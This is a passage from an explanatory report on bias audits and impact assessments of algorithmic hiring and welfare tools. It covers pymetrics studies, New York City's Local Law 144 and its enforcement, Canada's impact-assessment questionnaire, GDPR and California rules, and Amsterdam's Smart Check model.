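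BABL AI discloses all of this and states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". It also refers to the "current absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms. But the summary for clients presents the audit as ensuring that the company's tools are "fair and unbiased". An employer who reads only the summary would think BABL AI had reached a much stronger conclusion than it did.

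### Two studies of pymetrics

Researchers at Northeastern University examined pymetrics more directly in the summer of 2020, before Harver acquired it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) explains that pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, which it paid before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they could publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem.

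In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget, and his agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, which makes the audit look less independent, although the researchers state that the company's staff did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The team's report to pymetrics, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describes a test of the company's narrow claim that it checked each model before deployment and released only those with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The company provided its source code and the files from seven completed client projects, five of which it said it had picked at random. For one project it also provided the data.

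Wilson and colleagues found that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or sex to make predictions. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the data on a client's current employees. A data scientist at pymetrics could have released a model without running the check, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague, which the researchers considered reasonable protection.

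Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact on Black applicants at roughly a tenth of the positions they tested. Both results can be accurate because they concern different people. Pymetrics checked a test group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each protected group, while the later study examined the people who actually applied for each job.

A model might pass 50% of White players and 45% of Black players in the test group, a ratio of 0.9. If the applicants for one job play the games differently, the same model might pass 50% of White and 38% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. Wilson and colleagues warned that they could not directly verify whether the test group was representative of job applicants.

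Pymetrics told the researchers that it also tested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. This reassured them, but they had not audited those later tests. The findings of Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the tests did not prevent adverse impact at many positions, although neither study shows why. Pymetrics may have later replaced some of the affected models.

The number of models audited also matters. Suppose Wilson and colleagues had checked the real applicants for seven randomly chosen positions. Given the rate found later, they would still have had a 46% chance of finding no adverse impact on Black applicants in any of the seven.

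It is unclear from the 2025 letter whether the problem persists. Black applicants went from having the lowest selection rate of the four largest racial groups in the earlier data to having the highest rate in Harver's 2024 data. Better models may explain the change. But disparities at individual positions weren't visible in the earlier pooled figures, so an auditor would need the 2024 results for each position to check whether such disparities remain.

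The contract that Bommasani and colleagues signed gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper before publication. The company could require the researchers to remove confidential information, and could request a further delay of up to 30 days to file patents, but it could not veto their findings. However, it could have cut the research short, because either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the university would have to stop using the data.

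Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

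## New York City's bias audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 after two postponements. The law bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

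### What an employer has to do

The law applies to jobs based at least part-time at a New York City office and to remote jobs associated with one. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers screening at any stage. An employer therefore needs an audit if it uses software to shortlist applicants, even if people make the final choice. It does not need one if it uses software to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

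The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, or its scoring rate if the tool gives scores, and uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity (seven categories) and by the fourteen combinations of the two. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But auditors need no licence or approval from the city, and their clients choose them.

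Audits should normally use records of real decisions. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several companies' records if the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The companies can have been hiring for different types of positions, so the rules permit the kind of pooling that hid disparities in the pymetrics data. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data, though the source of the data must be included in the published summary. The agency does not let auditors infer applicants' race or sex, which rules out methods such as BISG.

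The employer posts the audit summary on the employment section of its website, with the numbers and ratios for each category and the date it began using the tool. It must keep the summary there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It does not have to send a copy to the city, which keeps no public register of audits.

Candidates who live in the city must receive notice ten business days before the employer uses the tool. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, objected in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. The final rule largely avoids this problem by letting an employer post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any job. But someone who reads a general notice still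 doesn't know whether the tool will score their own application.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the rule employers don't have to provide one. Unless another law entitles them to an alternative, as disability law might, applicants can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying. The law firm DLA Piper nevertheless describes the provision as a right to "opt out" in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

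Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advert. An employer that commits one violation a day would owe at most $547,500 a year.

Under Local Law 144, an employer cannot be fined for a low impact ratio, no matter how low. The city's rule implementing the law includes a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, of whom there are only twelve. An employer that published those figures would have complied with the law and could keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law prohibited it.

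The law relies on publicity to improve hiring. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), it was meant to help applicants make better-informed choices and to encourage fairer tools by putting employers' and vendors' reputations under pressure. This approach can only work if employers accept that the law covers them.

### How the rules narrowed the definition

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The final rule limits this phrase to three situations, in which an employer:

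- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output
- gives that output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed rule defined the tools too narrowly. Groves and colleagues attribute the narrowing to industry lobbying and conclude that most companies came to regard their tools as exempt. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the rule, so they were not neutral in the dispute.

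If a recruiter reads only the fifty résumés ranked highest by the tool described earlier, the ranking alone eliminates the other 950 applicants, so the law covers the tool. Another company might buy the same tool but give its score a weight of 30%, with 35% each for years of experience and a skills test. This company needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. But if the tool takes ten points off a woman's score because of an employment gap, she still loses three points overall, which could keep her from getting an interview.

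Software also falls outside the law if people write all its rules by hand, because the definition requires a computer to set at least some of the inputs and their weights. As Groves and colleagues note, this excludes software even if someone manually set its weights to discriminate. An ordinary statistical model that learns its weights from past hires would fit the definition, so they go too far in saying that it covers only deep learning.

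Without some limit on the audit requirement, a small firm that glanced at a software-generated score might have to pay for an audit every year. But New York's limit depends on how much weight an employer gives the score, which outsiders can't observe. The employer makes that judgement itself, and Wright and colleagues found no formal procedure for challenging it.

### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

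The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its use falls outside the law's definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or be withholding it unlawfully. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit can't be called a violation, and the public can't tell whether the employer has complied, because the employer itself decides whether the law covers it.

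The researchers contacted employers to check their results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The study probably missed some notices, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see any that employers sent by email or post. The sample was also not typical of the city, since most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates and many of the jobs were professional. A bigger limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows how many of them use a covered tool, so even a perfect search would not give a compliance rate.

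The search also showed that the law did little to help ordinary applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. None of the audits they found explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clear explanation would not let applicants compare the hiring tool with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for their recruiters.

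### Why an employer might not publish

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The tools on the market may have been that fair, but there is some evidence that employers published mainly the favourable results.

Part of that evidence comes from Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Some interviewees said that many, if not most, of the tools they knew of had ratios below four-fifths. Clients of several audit firms paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had removed its audit, which showed ratios below four-fifths in two demographic categories. The employer, which did not reply to the researchers, may have stopped using the tool.

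The interviews are modest evidence, because sixteen people are too few to show how often employers withhold audits, and auditors benefit from stricter enforcement, which brings them more clients. But the motive for withholding audits is plausible, because Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish figures that a rejected applicant could use in a disparate-impact claim. Wright and colleagues suggest that company lawyers may consider a possible city fine less risky than a discrimination lawsuit. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish.

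Groves and colleagues also found that auditors struggled to get data. Vendors usually hold the records and build the models, but the city made employers responsible for the audits, partly because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction. An employer can therefore be responsible for an audit that it can't produce without its vendor's help. The interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor legitimate, and the researchers found that people calling themselves auditors were performing four different roles.

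Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. One commenter on the draft rule argued that the usual alternative is a recruiter who scans a résumé for ten seconds and keeps no record of the reasons. That is a fair objection to a law that requires audits only of software, although the experiments with fictitious résumés show that outsiders can test human recruiters too.

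### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues carried out the broadest study of the audits themselves. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contain 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the difference doesn't measure how many companies evaded it, but it does show that the public can see little of the market.

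About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, the researchers couldn't tell which was used. Test data can make an audit meaningless. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so about half of each group would score above the median and the impact ratios would be close to 1 no matter how the real tool treats people. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

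When audits used historical data, readers often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". This may be lawful, because the rules allow companies to share an audit, but an applicant comparing the four employers would seem to be looking at four tests when there may have been only one. Employers can also set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a shared result may not be accurate for any of them.

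Many audit reports lacked basic information. In 86% of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not identify the job. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the rule's definition. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

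Even the sample audit in the city's own rule contains this kind of mistake. One table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but the next table, which divides them by sex, shows 172 of 395. The 13 missing applicants could be people of unknown sex, but they can't account for the 32 missing selections.

Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks less favourable to the tools than Wright and colleagues' collection, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Much of the difference may come from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit reports 23 ratios. If each independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the rate in the earlier collection, about 42% of audits would contain a low ratio. A single low ratio, often for a small group, is therefore weak evidence against a tool. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

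The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have missed the yearly deadline, or stopped using the tool and no longer needed an audit. Some companies posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's figures. Comparing reports from year to year does not reveal much about compliance if nobody has to explain why an audit has disappeared.

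### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the system was "ineffective".

DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.) According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology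 office when it decided which companies had complied.

DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. This may matter more than the number of violations, because the agency was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and had no routine way to find those that had published nothing.

For those employers, the agency waited for complaints. It received only two during the period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The agency's website did not clearly explain how to complain either.

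Better call handling would help, but someone who suspects a violation may have little to report. DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation, but an applicant who never received the required notice may not know that a tool exists.

Six months earlier, in June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had acknowledged some of these difficulties to the City Council. She said that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also noted that there had been few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

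In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor the annual deadline, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

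These refusals undermine the agency's defence. Two complaints in two years is not reassuring, because the Comptroller had just shown that applicants often couldn't recognise a violation and report it easily. The agency also can't infer much from having found no unpublished audits, because it does not look for them.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller later found that the law does allow proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it, so the weak enforcement was at least partly the agency's choice.

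### Enforcement in 2026

The city's enforcement agency now has a more combative leader, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner around the start of 2026. By May, the agency had authority to employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had filled only 409 of the positions. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given to the City Council, describes a long list of cases, including actions that obtained $5 million from three delivery apps that had underpaid workers, but none involving Local Law 144.

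In November, the law firm WilmerHale reported that the agency had a new research and analytics division and was paying attention to algorithmic decisions. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Even so, no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The City Council held its first citywide hearing on AI on 5 October 2026. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Local Law 144 would be an obvious candidate for enforcement, but the agency would have to reconsider its refusal to search for violations.

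Introduction 2602, one of the bills before the Council, would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone markets, sells or deploys them. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposes it. Tomkowitz (2026) argues in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that the bill could become a system of advance approval and does not adequately separate high-risk from low-risk uses. The Chief's *Bill would study effects of AI on public-sector workers* (2026) reported that in mid-October council members were still considering how to regulate AI.

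Local Law 144 appears unchanged. DCWP's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still refers to the 2021 law and the rule that the agency began enforcing in July 2023. A separate measure, Local Law 25 of 2026, requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* uses the existing definition of an automated employment decision tool without changing it.

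### Faults in the law and limits of auditing

Much of New York City's trouble with bias audits is a failure to get them done, published and checked, though it is often described as a failure of the audits themselves. Asking which problems would remain if the city rewrote the law and enforced it properly helps separate the two.

| Problem in New York | What a better law could change | What would remain |
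|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, or make employers file their reasons for claiming an exemption | Some disputes at the edges of the definition |
| Audits are hard to find, and old ones disappear | Require employers to file every audit in a permanent public register | Very little |
| One audit mixes employers and jobs | Require separate results where the numbers allow | Small employers and jobs with too few applicants |
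| Test data may have nothing to do with real use | Set standards for test data and require an early follow-up with real decisions | A new tool has no record of real decisions |
| Many applicants' race or sex is unknown | Require a follow-up survey of a random sample | People may still decline to answer |
| A ratio does not show why groups differ | Require other tests and evidence about the job | Judgements about what counts as a fair reason |

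The first two problems are specific to this law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register and audits in a standard format that includes the tool's version number. A register would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching and let the agency see immediately who had missed a deadline. But a register alone would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would have nothing to file. Requiring that employer to file a short explanation would give an investigator a statement to check.

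The problems with data are harder to classify because only some of them result from the city's choices. City officials could reverse their decisions to let employers pool unrelated jobs and to leave test data unregulated. But no rule can give a small employer thousands of applicants or a new tool a record of past use. In those cases a paired test would be more informative than random scores.

The last row describes a limit of the kind of audit New York chose. Even if impact ratios were reported honestly, completely and publicly, they would not show whether the résumé tool's penalty for employment gaps is justified.

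## Impact assessments before a system is used

In an impact assessment, an organisation has to justify its choices in writing, ideally before it builds or buys the system. If a hiring system would penalise applicants for employment gaps, for example, the organisation has to justify that penalty.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US federal agencies must describe the environmental effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead. They don't have to choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Governments later adapted the method to privacy, human rights and police technology, and then to algorithms.

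Suppose a government department pays a disability benefit and receives 20,000 applications a year. It wants software to score each application for likely errors and send the top 10% to officers, who ask for more documents and so delay payment by about eight weeks. The assessors first describe the system, including what it predicts, from which data, and what officers do with the score. They then list the people it affects and rate each possible harm, often by multiplying two scores from 1 to 5:

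$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity}$$

A wrongful delay might score 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which multiply to a risk of 12, while a leak of medical records might score 1 and 5, for a risk of 5. The department therefore deals with the delay first, perhaps by paying a provisional benefit during the check. It records its reasoning and who approved it, and reviews the assessment after launch or when the system changes.

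The scores look more exact than they are, since a harm rated 4 is not necessarily twice as likely as one rated 2. They also depend on whom the assessors have in mind. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants have conditions for which medical letters often arrive late, and the software flags 500 of them (25%) but only 1,500 of the other 18,000 (8%). Assessors who think about applicants in general will see a 10% chance of delay and may not notice that the chance is 25% for this group.

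### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has the best-known compulsory impact assessment, required by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive was launched in 2019 and has applied to new systems since April 2020. An amendment of 24 June 2025 strengthened the rules on testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

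The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the provinces, private companies or the Canada Revenue Agency. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to any system that assists an official's judgement at any point in a decision about someone's rights or interests, even if the system only summarises a file. A Canadian department would therefore have to assess the tool in the New York example, which needed no audit there because the employer gave its score a weight of only 30%. The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

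Departments assess a system by filling in an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (the steps taken to manage those risks). They do this at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the final results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the maximum points for each area. The last column gives invented scores for the disability benefit system.

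| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, whether clients are disadvantaged or disabled | 22 | 13 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected characteristics | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 8 | 6 |
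| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 34 |
| Data | Personal information, security, measures against bias | 55 | 26 |
| **Total** | | **169** | **98** |

The department can earn up to 77 further points for mitigation: 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as data checks, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge decisions. If $R$ is the risk total and $M$ the mitigation total, the final score $C$ is

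$$C = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \ge 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The department divides $C$ by 169 and uses the resulting percentage to find the impact level. Level I covers results up to 25%, level II covers 26% to 50%, level III covers 51% to 75%, and level IV covers 76% and above.

Each level brings its own duties. The government's draft of the 2025 amendment, Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), set them out as follows:

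| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender, age, disability and race | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Explanation | A general one, published | Also individual reasons when a client is refused | As level II | As level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
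| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 version of the directive already required human decisions and senior approval at the top two levels. The draft also extended the duty to tell clients that a system is in use to cover level I.

### What one point can change

The benefit system's 98 points are 58% of the maximum. If the department scores 61 for mitigation, just under the 80% threshold of 61.6, the system stays at level III. With 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score, which falls to 83.3, or 49%. The system then drops to level II, which doesn't require a human to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the system.

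This is a large reward for one point, especially as the mitigation questions mainly concern whether the department has procedures, not the results of those procedures. The safeguards the directive requires at each level don't lower the level by themselves, but the department fills in the questionnaire again before launch, and any safeguards it has added by then could count towards the threshold.

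Under the instructions, the department should also choose the option with the lowest score whenever it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but it makes a system look less risky when the department can't answer the risk questions. If the department could not answer questions worth 15 of its 98 points, the risk score would fall to 83, which is again level II.

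Data accounts for more points than the effects on people, so a system with no points for data and the maximum score in every other area would reach only 67%, or level III. That level seems hard to defend for a system that could do irreversible harm.

Expert reviewers are supposed to catch such problems. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they first check the department's answers against the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They also look for evidence that the system was tested for bias, though they need not reproduce its outputs. The department picks its reviewers and may pay them, which the guide treats as a possible conflict of interest. The department can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review.

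Departments must also develop a process for testing data and models for unintended bias before launch. Testing matters because a questionnaire cannot measure a disparity. But the directive has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and no score on the questionnaire disqualifies a system from use.

### What departments have published

Canadian government departments had published 22 impact assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada told Parliament in *CIMM* (2023) that it had published seven by December 2023.

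The AI register that the federal government released in November 2025 lists 409 systems. Many of them make no decisions about anyone's rights, so the gap between 409 systems and 22 assessments doesn't measure non-compliance. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86% of the registered systems internally, for efficiency. As in New York, the organisation that runs a system is the first to judge whether the rules cover it. In Canada, though, outsiders can use the register to find a system and ask why it has no assessment.

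The register's entries may not help much in judging whether a tool influences decisions. Das and colleagues found that the entries describe technical capabilities but systematically leave out information needed for that judgment, including how much discretion officials have, how officials are trained and how uncertain the outputs are. The study examined the register, not the assessments, which cover some of these matters in more depth.

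The quality of the assessments has varied. Two officials who run the scheme said in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* that IT departments had often led the early ones, and one suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to do them. Both thought that quality improves when legal and subject experts take part, as they had at the immigration department. The officials have a stake in the scheme, though, and their accounts don't show whether better assessments led to fairer systems.

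Outsiders can still learn something useful from a published assessment. The Government of Canada released one for a machine-learning model that ranks employment insurance cases so that officers deal first with those that matter most to claimants or the programme. The safeguards include random manual spot checks, which could reveal mistakes in low-ranked cases that officers might otherwise never examine closely. To find discrimination, however, the department would also have to compare the mistakes across groups. The government's scheme also covers hiring, as its *Open Government Portal* lists a published assessment for a staffing pilot with a tool called Knockri.

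### Europe and California

Since 2018, the GDPR has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The requirement covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious effects, so it would normally apply to both the résumé tool and the benefit system. The organisation describes the system, judges whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and chooses safeguards. It must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate".

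If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation has to consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority can then give advice or forbid the use. This power is stronger than any in New York's law, but it depends on the organisation admitting that its safeguards are not enough.

California's privacy regulator adopted its own rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds of size or data use, but not to public bodies. Among other cases, they require an assessment when a business uses automated technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in a "significant decision" about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education or health care. A hiring tool can fall outside this definition if a recruiter understands its score, weighs it against other information and has the power to overrule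 it. If the recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 résumés, the other 950 applicants don't get that review, so the rules would probably cover the tool.

| Regime | Who assesses | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | At the start of design and again before launch, then on a schedule | The public |
| GDPR | Any organisation that decides how to use the personal data | Before high-risk use, with a review when the risk changes | The organisation, and the regulator if it asks or if a high risk remains |
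| California's rules | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Before a new use, or by the end of 2027 for existing ones, with a review every three years | The business, with summary information for the regulator and the full report on request |

Applicants and claimants have no general right to read the European or Californian assessments. Businesses in California will first send summaries to the regulator in April 2028, mostly showing how many assessments each business did and what kinds of personal information those assessments covered. The regulator could not tell from a summary whether a hiring tool disadvantages women and would have to ask for the report, which the business must supply within 30 days.

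California's rules also treat discrimination as one of several harms to privacy that a business may consider. A company could therefore describe data security in full and say little about discrimination in hiring. However, a vendor must give its business customers the facts they need for their own assessments, which should help employers who cannot examine how the tools they buy work.

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, while Colorado has repealed a broad duty to assess high-risk systems.

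### Does early thought change the design?

Supporters of impact assessments argue that a faulty design is easiest to fix before anyone builds the system. At the planning stage, changing what the system will predict can take a department an afternoon. The same change could take a year once the department has signed a contract and trained its staff, and the people who made the mistake would have to admit it. Investigators can also use the written assessment later to see which alternatives the department considered.

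The evidence for this effect is thin. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on a trial of assessments in British health care and calls them a useful tool for accountability. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, cites research suggesting that starting early and using outside consultants helps officials understand how a policy causes its effects. That research concerned regulations in general, and better understanding doesn't always change a decision. None of these works compares similar systems built with and without an assessment, which would be a stronger test.

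Critics reply that organisations define harm narrowly and treat the assessment as paperwork. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that measures the impact of face recognition as the difference in accuracy between groups and aims to keep it within ten percentage points. The company could meet this target without measuring the distress or financial loss of people whom the system repeatedly fails to recognise. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) divides the assessment process into components, including the impacts assessed and the means of redress, and describes how each can fail.

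There is more direct evidence that assessments become paperwork. The Scottish review found several studies in which officials did the assessment after the key policy decisions, and some health impact assessment results came too late to reach the decision-makers. Kuehnert and colleagues examined vendors' fact sheets for US local governments and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Officials wanted to use the sheets to assess risk, but vendors often did not share that purpose. The coalition of governments that collects the sheets mainly checked that vendors had answered every question, not that the answers were accurate.

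Overlapping duties can make this worse. After Dutch public bodies tried out an assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) received recommendations to clarify how this assessment relates to the others that officials face, and to let municipalities that use the same algorithm share their work.

The fact sheets are voluntary, so a legal duty with penalties might produce better answers. Even so, Kuehnert and colleagues found that the sheets helped officials and vendors start a conversation, and an early conversation is much of what supporters hope for. Supporters and critics disagree mostly about what happens next. If the assessor alone chooses which harms to consider and interprets the result, the critics are probably right. Publication and outside review let other people add what the assessor left out, but someone still has to be willing to change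 the plan.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fair model to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review described the effort in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), working with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters access to several versions of the model and to data on how it had performed.

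Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. The city left out nationality, sex and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, hired outside consultants and tested for bias. It also consulted a 15-member council of benefit recipients and advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead.

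The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though it did not use nationality. The city suspected that its own past investigations were skewed, and reweighted the training data to correct for this. In a standard version of the method, the developer gives each past case a weight that depends on its group $g$ and outcome $y$:

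$$w_{g,y} = \frac{n_g\,n_y}{n\,n_{g,y}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $n_g$ the number in the group, $n_y$ the number with that outcome, and $n_{g,y}$ the number with both. In an invented set of 1,000 investigations, staff found a problem in 240 of 400 migrants' cases and 240 of 600 others. Each migrant's case with a problem gets a weight of (400 × 480) / (1,000 × 240), or 0.8, and each of the other cases with a problem gets 1.2. After the developer reweights all the cases, both groups have a problem rate of 48%, so the model is less likely to learn to associate migrants with fraud.

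The corrected model looked much better in the city's tests. But when the city ran it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, new disparities appeared in the other direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. In their own analysis, the reporters found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a disparity the city had not looked for.

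Reweighting may have contributed to the reversal. If many of the non-migrants with problems in the old files were women, giving those cases more weight could also have raised other women's scores. The people staff chose to investigate in the past may also have differed from ordinary applicants, so a correction that worked on them might not work on ordinary applicants. Pymetrics had a similar difficulty when it checked its models on past players and then used the models on real applicants.

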